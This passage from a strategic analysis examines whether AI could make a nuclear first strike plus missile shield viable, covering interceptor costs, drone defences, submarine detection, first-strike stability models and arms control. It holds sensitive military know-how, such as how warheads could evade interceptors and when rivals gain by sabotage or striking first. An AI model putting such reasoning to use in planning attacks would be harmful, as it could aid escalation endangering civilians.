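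Pimpale's hardware estimate combines the price of a very light satellite with the weight of a heavy one. He starts from the projected cost of Brilliant Pebbles and lowers it to allow for AI and mass production. But those weapons were meant to weigh about 45 kilograms, plus a housing of 9 to 45 kilograms, and no factory ever made them. At $100,000 for 1,000 kilograms, his interceptor would cost about four times as much per kilogram as an ordinary new car. Much of that weight is cheap fuel, but the rest includes an infrared sensor and a kill vehicle able to chase an accelerating missile. NFIRE, the missile-watching satellite that the United States launched in 2007, weighed 494 kilograms and cost about $113 million in today's money. One-off satellites are always expensive, so the price of a mass-produced interceptor must lie somewhere between $100,000 and $113 million.

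If Pimpale's price estimate were right, the constellation would do what he intends. By the formula used earlier, 33,000 interceptors provide one shot at each of 16 missiles rising from a surviving submarine, even if the missiles burn for only 100 seconds. His 100,000 would provide three. With a kill probability of 0.55, one or two of the 16 missiles would get through on average, and ground-based interceptors would have to stop their warheads. If the missiles burned for 190 seconds, the constellation would have about 15 shots at each.

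His prices would also help the defender more than he claims. Countering each Chinese silo at Hami requires about 250 interceptors in orbit, or 1,000 over 20 years, which would cost $200 million at his price. A new ICBM might cost $500 million, so defence would be cheaper than attack, at least until China replaced its missiles with faster-burning ones. In the shorter article's simpler example, AI lowers the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million, so building interceptors becomes rational. That comparison works for ground-based interceptors that can reach the missile, but 250 interceptors in orbit would cost $25 million, 25 times as much as the missile.

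### Cheap drones beneath the warheads

Small interceptor drones like those both sides build in the war in Ukraine could be another way to make missile defence cheaper. They ram other drones and cost thousands of dollars rather than millions. A warhead falling at several kilometres per second would be destroyed if it hit almost any object of a hundred grams or more, so an interceptor doesn't have to be fast if it can get into the warhead's path in time. Satellites could predict that path, and a drone could climb to about 3 kilometres and wait. If each drone cost $30,000 and the defender sent five at each warhead, stopping a missile with ten warheads would take $1.5 million worth of drones, far less than the missile costs.

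Better tracking makes this more plausible than it was in the Cold War. The United States is putting up satellites meant to track even dim, low-flying gliders precisely enough to guide an interceptor, and Pimpale expects the system to be working by 2027. A drone that flies at 300 kilometres per hour covers 75 kilometres in 15 minutes, but the defender may not know that early which objects are warheads. If the atmosphere has slowed the decoys enough to tell them apart a minute before impact, the drone can travel 5 kilometres, and covering the contiguous United States takes about 100,000 stations. Five drones at each would cost $15 billion. If the decoys fall behind only in the last ten seconds, the drone can travel about 800 metres, and the same coverage costs about $550 billion. Defending against an attacker that aims 20 warheads at one place would multiply either figure by 20, because the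 defender cannot know which place to reinforce.

The scheme also assumes that warheads fall along a fixed path. Turbulence moves them by metres, and an attacker could steer them, as the United States did with the finned warhead of its Pershing II missile. Even small fixed winglets would produce a sideways force at the speed of a falling warhead. A warhead that turned at 5 g for two seconds would move nearly 100 metres sideways, while a drone accelerating at 1 g could move 20 metres in that time. The drone could throw out fragments instead, but it would need about 200 kilograms of metal to put 100 grams in every square metre of a circle only 25 metres in radius.

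The drones' limited altitude is a further weakness when the target is a city. A warhead of several hundred kilotons damages ordinary buildings over the widest area if it explodes two or three kilometres up, which is about where the drones would be waiting. An attacker could set it to explode somewhat higher, and the explosion would also knock out the drones below before the next warhead arrived.

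A defence of cities against Russia would have to stop all but about one warhead in 31,000. Small drones fly badly in storms, and on most days at least one large American city has bad weather. Heavier decoys that survive part of the descent would make the defence's task harder. Drones could make a nuclear attack more expensive without making it survivable for the country attacked.

Drones would be much better at protecting missile silos, because a warhead has to explode on or near the ground to destroy a silo. A hundred drones at each of China's 320 new silos would cost about $1 billion. If AI makes such drones cheap, they will help any state that wants its missiles to survive a first strike, including the rival a would-be hegemon hopes to disarm.

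### How fast engineering work is changing

Pimpale's timetable rests on a trend in the length of task that AI systems can complete on their own. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls this the time horizon and defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Pimpale expected models to manage tasks of several days in the early 2030s. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend held, a model could do a full month of a skilled person's work by about September 2027. His dates for software therefore look too late.

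But most of METR's tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Pimpale judged current models poor at physical reasoning, although he thinks better training data would fix that. An interceptor's guidance software resembles the work that models already do well, but its motors, seals and sensors have to work in a vacuum after years in storage. Engineers learn whether they do by building and breaking them.

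At Google DeepMind, AI has sped up even software work less than one might expect. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A month later, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may refer to different periods or measures. In either case, writing code was only one of the steps that limited progress, and a weapons programme has more steps that no computer can do.

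Flight testing is the clearest of these. It takes 59 realistic tests to be fairly sure of catching a fault that occurs one time in 20. Those tests would take 12 years at the rate the navy tests its Trident missile, or a little over a year at one a week. Cheap interceptors would help, because a government that could build them for a few million dollars each could afford to fire them often, although it would also need cheap targets and crews to run the tests. Frequent testing is probably the most underrated part of the optimistic case, since rocket companies have improved their designs by failing often.

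### Recognising warheads and deciding when to fire

AI could help a defence pick out warheads by combining data from several radars and infrared sensors and by detecting differences too slight for human-written rules. No government has published a test in which such a system found a warhead among realistic decoys. Winter-Levy, the Carnegie analyst, told 80,000 Hours that the main obstacle is training data. A machine-learning system needs many reliable examples of other countries' decoys, which those countries hide. If they expect someone to be watching, they can also stage misleading missile tests so that the system is trained on false examples.

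Better software cannot tell a balloon with a warhead inside from an empty one if both give off the same heat and the same radar echo. The laser layer in Pimpale's plan would give the sensors new information. A strong pulse would boil off a thin layer of the object's surface, and the escaping vapour would push the object. The same push would change the speed of a 1-kilogram balloon 300 times as much as that of a 300-kilogram warhead. Pimpale points out that this takes less energy than destroying a missile, and that Lockheed Martin built a 300-kilowatt solid-state laser in 2023. Nobody has put such a weapon in orbit, and it would have to test every object in the cloud within minutes. An attacker could respond with fewer, heavier decoys, but its missiles would then carry fewer warheads.

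Faster decisions would bring a smaller gain. In the calculations by Lair and colleagues, cutting the release time from 30 seconds to 15 reduces the constellation needed over Hami by 16 percent. Against missiles that burn for 100 seconds, the reduction is 32 percent. General Guetlein has called command and control the programme's "secret sauce". AI may well be good at assigning thousands of interceptors to targets, but it cannot give people more time to decide.

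*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how users tend to overestimate a new technology at first and stop looking for its mistakes. Later they may trust it too little. Misplaced trust is a particular risk with warning systems, because developers have no record of real nuclear attacks to train them on and have to use simulated ones. A leader who trusts a missile shield too much may start a crisis that ends in disaster, while one who trusts it too little gains no coercive leverage from it.

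### Factories

To put 100,000 interceptors in orbit within three to five years, a state would have to build and launch 20,000 to 33,000 a year, or 55 to 90 a day. Each year's launches would be two or three times the size of the Starlink constellation. If interceptors lasted five years, the state would then have to replace 20,000 a year to maintain the defence. At the interceptor weight Pimpale gives, the first 100,000 would take some 5,700 Falcon 9 launches, or 1,000 launches of a rocket that could carry 100 tonnes.

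Pimpale names production as the largest technical uncertainty in his plan. Much of the knowledge that keeps a factory running is in its workers' skills and habits, and AI cannot learn it from documents. His forecast doesn't depend on better robots, which would shorten the work further. Guetlein has a similar doubt about the much smaller American programme. He told a House subcommittee in April that the technology existed but that nobody yet knew whether the United States could build it affordably at scale, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

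### Finding submarines and missile trucks

AI may help a first strike more than it helps missile defence, because it is already good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of data. Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours how a navy might use it to find and track submarines. Software would combine sonar recordings, measurements of the small magnetic disturbance caused by a steel hull, and satellite radar images of faint wakes on the surface. Underwater drones would then follow whatever it found. The US Navy has worked on part of this in Task Force Ocean, which set out to build ocean datasets and train a system to track better than people do.

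Pimpale would add satellites that send pulses of light into the sea, and cites work suggesting that some frequencies could detect a submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. But even in the clearest water, blue-green light fades to about a third of its strength every 40 metres. A pulse that went down 200 metres and back would return at about 1/20,000 of its original strength, before any other loss. Submarines can also dive deeper, and their owner can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers to create false contacts. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy recommended, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

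Missile trucks are easier to find, and Pimpale rates this as the part of his plan most likely to work. In his account, radar satellites detect trucks on open roads, so the defender covers remote roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar. Optical satellites can see through the mesh in daylight, so the defender adds cloth. The attacker then develops lasers that detect exhaust gas leaking from the tunnels, and the defender seals the tunnels or runs the trucks on electric power. Each early countermeasure takes the defender weeks or months and needs no AI. The last ones are expensive and leave the trucks confined to a few known tunnels, which removes much of the advantage of using trucks.

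Building the shield in Pimpale's plan would also make the first strike less likely to succeed. The strike has the best chance against a rival that suspects nothing and keeps its missile trucks in their garrisons. But the shield would take years to build, and he accepts that nobody could disguise it. A rival that saw 100,000 interceptors going up would disperse its trucks and send more submarines to sea long before the shield was finished.

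Software is different because rivals may never learn that a state has improved it. Winter-Levy thinks dangerous gaps between states are most likely to arise in software, because a state that suddenly made better use of the intelligence it already collects could gain an advantage that others had no reason to prepare for.

### How large a lead it would take

If AI made interceptors and missiles ten times cheaper for both sides, the ratio between their costs would not change, so the leader needs its own costs to fall further than its rival's. With the cheapest hardware and a single perfect shot, defending against an attack from Hami cost about 9 times as much as the attack. At the Congressional Budget Office's satellite price, countering ten extra missiles cost about 130 times as much as the missiles. To break even, the leader would have to cut its costs by a factor 9 to 130 times larger than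 its rival's.

Suppose AI halved the cost of military hardware every year, and a rival made the same gains later. A lead of seven months, Pimpale's estimate of the current American lead over China, would give the leader a cost advantage of about 1.5 to 1. A three-year lead would give 8 to 1, and a seven-year lead 128 to 1. Yearly halving is a generous assumption, since even the price of reaching orbit, a major engineering success, has halved only about every seven or eight years since 1993. Construction would also take much longer than seven months, so China would have the same tools before the United States had finished a fifth of the shield.

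A country with a larger economy needs a smaller lead. The United States could outspend Russia by about 15 to 1, so it would need a cost advantage of about 9 to 1 at the higher ratio and none at the lower one. Russia also has little AI industry of its own. But these figures cover only the race to add missiles, and Russia already has some 1,600 warheads on its missiles and several ways to get around the interceptors.

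A rival with good AI would use it to design decoys and faster-burning engines, protect its command networks and make its missiles cheaper. Lalwani, citing the RAND researcher Edward Geist, suggested that AI could also improve deception, which would offset some of its benefit to surveillance. Pimpale answers that the more advanced side will move through the cycle of measure and countermeasure faster. That is probably right when software competes with software, as in disguising and recognising decoys. Speed matters less when the weaker side can respond with netting, more warheads or a weapon that arrives by sea. A lagging state might also try to sabotage the leader's AI projects before the lead became decisive.

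Lalwani and Winter-Levy conclude that deterrence will probably survive, because attackers keep large advantages over missile defences and a state doesn't need the best AI to hide or add weapons. But if AI capabilities turned into military ones faster than rivals could adapt, they think there could be periods in which a second strike was at risk. They doubt that governments could exploit such a period quickly, since adapting plans, training and institutions to a new technology usually takes far longer than inventing it.

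*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between theirs and Pimpale's. It argues that a nuclear deterrent gives a state time, which is useful only if the state can improve its own AI and forces in the meantime. China could do that, but Russia could not, and its influence would shrink until nuclear weapons were all it had left. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome because they have few warheads and depend more on others.

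The argument about Russia assumes that Russia cannot get AI from anyone else. Pimpale expects it to rely on open models several years behind the best, but the strongest open models today are Chinese and only some months behind. China would also have good reason to help, because if the United States no longer had to fear Russian retaliation, it could concentrate on Chinese missiles. Economic decline also would not by itself disable Russia's missile submarines. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, as Winter-Levy noted, and they have had little success in forcing it to concede anything it considers vital.

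A moderate AI lead could nevertheless change the most against North Korea, which has a small arsenal and no serious AI industry. Its mountains and tunnels offer many hiding places, but its missile trucks have only a small road network to move on. Cheaper interceptors, frequent testing and better tracking might together give the United States a good chance of stopping what North Korea could fire at American cities, though Seoul would remain as exposed as before.

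## The danger while a shield is being built

A shield that let its builder coerce Russia or China would take years to build, and for most of that time their missiles could still get through. Both would have reason to act before it was finished, and the builder would know this. Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side gains by striking first, and a half-built shield can destroy that stability even if no government wants a war.

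### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) explains the danger with the example of a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other has the same fear, so either may shoot just to avoid being shot.

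Nuclear states are in a similar position when an attack could destroy their weapons on the ground. The online post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes Schelling's warning that a state too able to attack by surprise might push its enemy into striking first. Schelling argued that a deterrent threat works only if it comes with an implied promise not to attack an enemy who complies. A shield makes that promise harder to believe, because the shield's owner has less to lose by breaking it.

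*Keynes Goes Nuclear*, an essay on the history of the idea, traces it to a 1958 paper by Schelling. He had trained as a Keynesian economist, and he treated deterrence as a system that adjusts to disturbances. A crisis dies down if each round of alarm is smaller than the last, and ends in war if each is larger. Which happens depends largely on how well both sides protect the weapons they would use to retaliate.

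The calculation above with Clark Clifford's figures generalises. If a leader's country would suffer damage a by striking first and b if the enemy struck first, then striking first reduces the expected damage when the probability q of an enemy attack is greater than a/b.

### What half a shield does

General Glenn Kent, who had worked in the 1960s on the cost of defending cities, later turned this comparison into a method at the RAND Corporation. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that cutting both arsenals did little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapons and how states based them mattered more than their numbers. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) then added missile defences to the analysis.

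The following example uses invented forces but the same kind of comparison:

1. Each side has 1,000 warheads. Of these, 800 sit in 200 silos, four to a missile, and 200 are on submarines that the enemy cannot find.
2. The side that strikes first fires two warheads at each silo. Each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying it, so eight silos survive. The attacker fires its other 600 warheads at cities.
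3. The victim retaliates against cities with 232 warheads, the 200 at sea and 32 from the surviving silos.
4. If n warheads arrive, they destroy a share 1 − e^(−n/300) of the country's cities and industry. By this formula 200 warheads destroy about half, close to McNamara's figure for industry.

One side then builds a shield that can stop a fixed number of warheads heading for its cities. The table shows the damage that side suffers.

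| Warheads the shield can stop | Damage if the builder strikes first | Damage if the rival strikes first | Fear of attack (q) at which the builder gains by striking first | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 86% | 62% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 36% | 81% | 44% | 0.21 |
| 200 | 10% | 74% | 14% | 0.09 |
| 300 | 0 | 63% | any | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0 | 49% | any | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0 | 28% | any | 0.10 |
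| 600 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.23 |

Without a shield, striking first reduces the builder's own losses only if it thinks an attack is more likely than not. A shield that stops 300 warheads could not stop a full attack, but it could stop the 232 warheads the other side would have left after a first strike, so even a slight suspicion favours attacking. With a shield that stops 600, the builder is safe whether it attacks or waits. Mikhail Gorbachev reportedly made much the same point at the Reykjavik summit, saying that the United States could not stop a Soviet first strike but might stop the weakened retaliation after an American one.

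The rival's losses are the same in every row, 54 percent if it strikes first and 86 percent if it waits and the builder attacks. It therefore gains by striking first only if it thinks an attack is at least 62 percent likely. But the rival can work out that the builder gains from attacking on even a slight suspicion, and may then come to think an attack is that likely. By waiting, the rival also loses its ability to retaliate. It could still destroy 54 percent of the builder's cities after an attack if there were no shield, but none of them once a shield could stop 300 warheads.

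The index in the last column combines both sides' incentives, using the cost formula from Canavan (2001), *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*. A side's cost is the damage it suffers plus 0.6 times the share of the enemy's cities left standing, where 0.6 is the weight Canavan gives to "moderately aggressive" opponents. The index is each side's cost of striking first divided by its cost of striking second, with the two ratios multiplied together. An index of 1 means neither side gains by striking first.

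The rise and fall in danger depends on the shield stopping a fixed number of warheads. If it instead stopped half of however many came, striking first would spare the builder about 31 percentage points of damage, almost the same as with no shield. Real defences have a limited stock of interceptors, so a fixed number is more realistic. The rival could also aim all 1,000 of its warheads at cities. The shield would then have to stop closer to 1,000 warheads than 600 to make the builder safe, and the dangerous middle stretch would be longer than in the table.

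In *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (1991), Chrzanowski, who ran such models at Lawrence Livermore, called them very crude and said they could answer only a narrow set of questions. He thought their main lesson, that states should base their forces where they can survive, was self-evident. The models leave out a leader's horror of starting a nuclear war, which is probably the strongest restraint.

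Uncertainty about who would strike first also discourages confrontation. Canavan modelled two equal opponents, each with 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 survivable ones. Even with five warheads on every vulnerable missile, a side would gain from starting a confrontation only if it had more than about an 88 percent chance of striking first. His results for unequal opponents are less reassuring, because a strong state could destroy a weak one's forces with a small part of its own. This gives the strong state a reason to strike while it can and the weak one a reason to strike before it loses everything.

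Kent and Thaler concluded that a nationwide defence on either side would generally erode first-strike stability. But they thought some level of defence might handle accidents, unauthorised launches and attacks by smaller states without that effect. The first phase of Reagan's programme seemed to exceed that level. The example is consistent with their view, since a shield that stops 100 warheads does modest harm.

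### What rivals may do before completion

The least violent response is to disperse warheads so that retaliation is harder to prevent. Suppose the rival in the example hid 600 of its warheads instead of 200. About 616 would then survive a first strike by the builder, more than the 600 the rival could fire at cities if it struck first. The builder would gain nothing by attacking first, whatever the size of its shield. Dispersal therefore calms a crisis more than the other responses do, although missiles on roads are easier to steal or misuse than those in a guarded base, and moving them out suddenly can look like preparation for war.

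Launch on warning is cheaper but much more dangerous, because it leaves leaders so little time to decide. By Pimpale's estimate, they need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a launch, while missiles from a submarine near the coast can reach inland targets in under ten. A government facing such an attack has to rush the decision or prepare it in advance.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If a country had one serious false alarm every ten years and a 5 percent chance of launching on it, the risk of a mistaken launch over a five-year construction programme would be about 2.5 percent. The false alarm rate and the chance of launching are both guesses, but a shield could raise the chance of launching, because leaders who expect to lose their deterrent by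 waiting have less reason to assume that a doubtful warning is false.

A government that is not sure it could decide in time may let officers or a machine launch without its order. Britain's letters to submarine commanders and the Soviet Dead Hand system addressed this problem. They preserve the ability to retaliate if the leadership is attacked, but leave fewer people who can stop a mistake.

Rivals may also attack the shield. Gomez (2020), in a briefing to the US command in charge of nuclear forces, argued that the effect of missile defence on stability depends on its owner's offensive forces and on how others respond. One response he listed was targeting the satellites and radars that a defence relies on, which risks unintended escalation. The same satellites warn of nuclear attack, so a state that lost them in a crisis could not tell whether its rival was weakening a shield or preparing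 a first strike. Chrzanowski (1990) similarly worried that if retaliatory forces depended on a few sensors, those sensors would invite a first strike.

Preventive war is the most extreme response to a shield under construction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the stronger side would have attacked before its rival had a usable arsenal. A state threatened by a shield would be attacking an enemy that already had thousands of warheads, which is far riskier.

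Suppose that, on Powell's scale from the discussion of coercion, a government would lose 90 by being forced from power and 100 in a nuclear war. Starting a nuclear war to avoid being deposed would make no sense, because the war would be worse. But suppose the government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the shield will one day be used to depose it, and it could stop the project by sabotage. Sabotage is then worth the risk as long as the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below 27 percent (0.3 × 90/100).

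### Why rivals would see it coming

Putting 27,000 interceptors above Hami would take about 1,100 Falcon 9 launches, which would take three years even at one launch a day. Warning satellites detect the heat of every launch, and radars and telescopes on the ground can follow what reaches orbit. A builder could claim the satellites were for communications, and outsiders might not be able to tell what each one carried, but the builder would find it hard to explain why they were spaced to keep missile fields in range.

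Because rivals can see the shield being built, they have time for slow and relatively safe responses, such as new warheads and more submarine patrols, but they also face a deadline. If the example's shield grew steadily from nothing to 600 warheads over five years, its capacity would pass 200 after 20 months and 400 after 40. The most dangerous period would therefore begin in the second year, long before the shield was complete. The constellation would be easiest to attack before then, while there were few interceptors to destroy.

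The builder also faces a deadline. If it expects its rival to finish new countermeasures in a few years, its advantage may be greatest in the middle of the programme. That gives it a reason to press its demands then, and gives the rival a reason to fear that it will. Sankaran notes that as early as 1957 the Gaither Committee, a US government panel, warned that a temporary technical lead, such as a reliable defence against missiles, could bring either the United States or the Soviet Union close to being able to annihilate the other.

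### Sabotage as deterrence in AI

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, expect a similar race over superintelligence. Under their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Expecting this, no state would try for dominance. They think the AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend clear steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and openness about what the data centres do. Their list of "superweapons" that AI might produce includes an anti-missile system that removes a rival's ability to strike back.

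Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and 60 percent likely that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold.

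The objections concern each of these steps:

- Nuclear weapons might survive even superintelligence, in which case China would have less to fear. Delaney thinks that attempts to disable a whole arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads.
- China might prefer to copy or steal American models and stay close behind.
- No event marks the moment when an AI project becomes intolerable. The United States could expand its computing power in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.
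- Attacks on American soil could provoke fierce retaliation.
- Sabotage might fail if developers moved their work into hardened underground sites or spread it over many places.

Delaney replies to several of them. For example, NATO has no exact rule for when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia is still cautious. An attacker could also start with small cyberattacks, which would show where its limits lie before the conflict became a war.

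Part of this logic applies to a missile shield. Interceptors are far easier to count than improvements in software, so a rival could name a limit, say 2,000 in orbit, and check whether the builder was respecting it. Destroying an unmanned satellite kills nobody, whereas bombing a data centre might kill hundreds. Both differences make threats to sabotage a shield more believable than threats to sabotage an AI project.

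But a rival has much less need to sabotage a shield, because it can buy more missiles instead. In the cost example above, ten extra missiles might cost the rival $5 billion and force the builder to spend $660 billion, and buying them risks no immediate war. A state that has fallen behind in superintelligence has no response that cheap. Sabotage becomes attractive mainly if interceptors become so cheap, or the builder adds them so fast, that extra warheads no longer help. AI might bring that about, and rivals would then have reason to attack the AI programme and the factories as well as the satellites. An attacker would have to keep destroying satellites for as long as the builder kept launching them, or hit the launch sites on the builder's own territory, which is about as provocative as bombing a data centre.

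### The case that defences are stabilising

Supporters of missile defence think this danger is exaggerated. Peters (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that a defence gives an enemy less reason to strike, because an attack is less likely to work. He adds that the United States had nuclear superiority for the first 15 years of the Cold War but did not attack the Soviet Union, nor did it attack China in the early 1960s. He denies that the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set off an arms race, and cites Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said of the Soviet Union: "When we build, they build, when we stop, they build."

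American restraint in the 1950s is evidence that a state with a large advantage need not use it. It is weaker evidence of how a weaker nuclear rival behaves when it expects to lose its deterrent, which is the main danger while a shield is being built. American officials did not trust Moscow to show similar restraint in the 1960s, and according to Sankaran, many US analysts believed that the Soviet Union would strike first if a breakthrough in defence gave it a favourable chance. The period since 2002 is also a weak test, because the United States deployed only 44 interceptors against ICBMs, and Russia began work on the Burevestnik missile after Washington announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

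Peters argues that, with three large nuclear powers, two might together be able to disarm the third although neither could do so alone. Mutual vulnerability between pairs of states then no longer guarantees that each can retaliate, and the country facing two opponents may need defences to protect its second strike. The Atlantic Council also proposes layered defences for American nuclear forces. Interceptors that guard silos rather than cities protect a country's ability to retaliate, so they reduce both sides' temptation to strike first. This is the strongest argument that missile defence can be stabilising, but it supports a different system from one meant to coerce.

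The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense*, an older paper, went further and called the absence of defences the root of crisis instability. The example gives this view some support when both sides have shields. If each can stop 600 warheads, neither can hurt the other with the attack plan in the example, and the index reaches 1. If each can stop only 300, the index falls to 0.03, lower than any row of the table, because each side could attack and escape retaliation but neither could survive waiting to be attacked.

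The danger therefore depends on how two rivals would get through the period when their shields are incomplete. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, thought that under some conditions the United States could reach Reagan's goal without either superpower having a great incentive to strike first along the way. They thought a stable transition was less likely if the defences were themselves vulnerable to attack, or if both sides kept deploying weapons able to destroy silos without protecting their own forces. Orbital interceptors are vulnerable to attack, and accurate warheads have since made silos easier to destroy. A state that wanted coercive power would also have no reason to let its rival build an equal shield.

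### Arms control

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 applied the opposite logic. If neither side could defend its cities, neither would need more missiles to be sure of retaliating or fear that the other could strike safely. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty's critics object to making vulnerability a goal. NIPP (2022), the institute where Costlow works, complains that American officials came to describe the exposure of US cities as useful and cancelled Safeguard, a system already being deployed. Yet Safeguard's main mission was to defend retaliatory forces, according to *Putin and Missile Defense Malaise*, so the treaty also restricted the kind of defence least likely to cause a crisis.

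In 1991, as a middle way after the Cold War, Senators Warner, Cohen and Lugar proposed 700 to 1,200 ground-based interceptors at five to seven sites, according to *Strategic Defenses* (2019). At four interceptors per warhead, 1,200 could engage up to 300 warheads. That matches the most dangerous row in the table, although the Soviet and American arsenals of the time were far larger than those in the example. In June 1992 the United States and Russia issued a joint statement on a Global Protection System, a plan for shared defence that was never carried out.

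The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. New START, the 2010 agreement on deployed strategic weapons, recognised a link between offensive and defensive arms but capped only the offensive ones. It expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year and that President Trump declined. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons.

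Washington wants a new agreement that includes China and covers every type of Russian nuclear weapon. China refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. In May 2026 Xi and Putin jointly called Golden Dome a threat to global strategic stability, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they declared nuclear war unwinnable and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no talks on limits. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, adds that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers. A reliable way to talk during a false alarm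 would be worth having even if no government gave up any weapons.

*What comes after New START?* (2026), from the Stanford research centre CISAC, argues that Trump can get his wider agreement only by discussing subjects uncomfortable for Washington. Missile defence is presumably one of them. Sankaran concludes from the 1960s that avoiding an arms race requires substantial limits on strategic defences.

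Other countries could easily check some limits on orbital interceptors, because they can count satellites and measure their orbits. If the interceptors' orbits went no further north than North Korea, they would mostly stay out of reach of Russia's northern silo fields, which might reassure Moscow. This would not help China, whose missiles at Hami are at almost the same latitude as North Korea's northern edge. The 5,600 interceptors needed to stop four fast-burning North Korean missiles could engage about 23 of the slower missiles at Hami at a time. That is a small share of the 110 there, but it might be a large share of those left after a first strike. A treaty would therefore also need to cap the number of interceptors, and probably require inspections before launch, since nobody can tell from the ground what a satellite contains.

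Software improvements are even harder to verify. An interceptor whose software can tell warheads from decoys looks the same as one whose software cannot, so limits on the number of interceptors able to stop an ICBM would have to be low enough to reassure rivals even if every interceptor worked.
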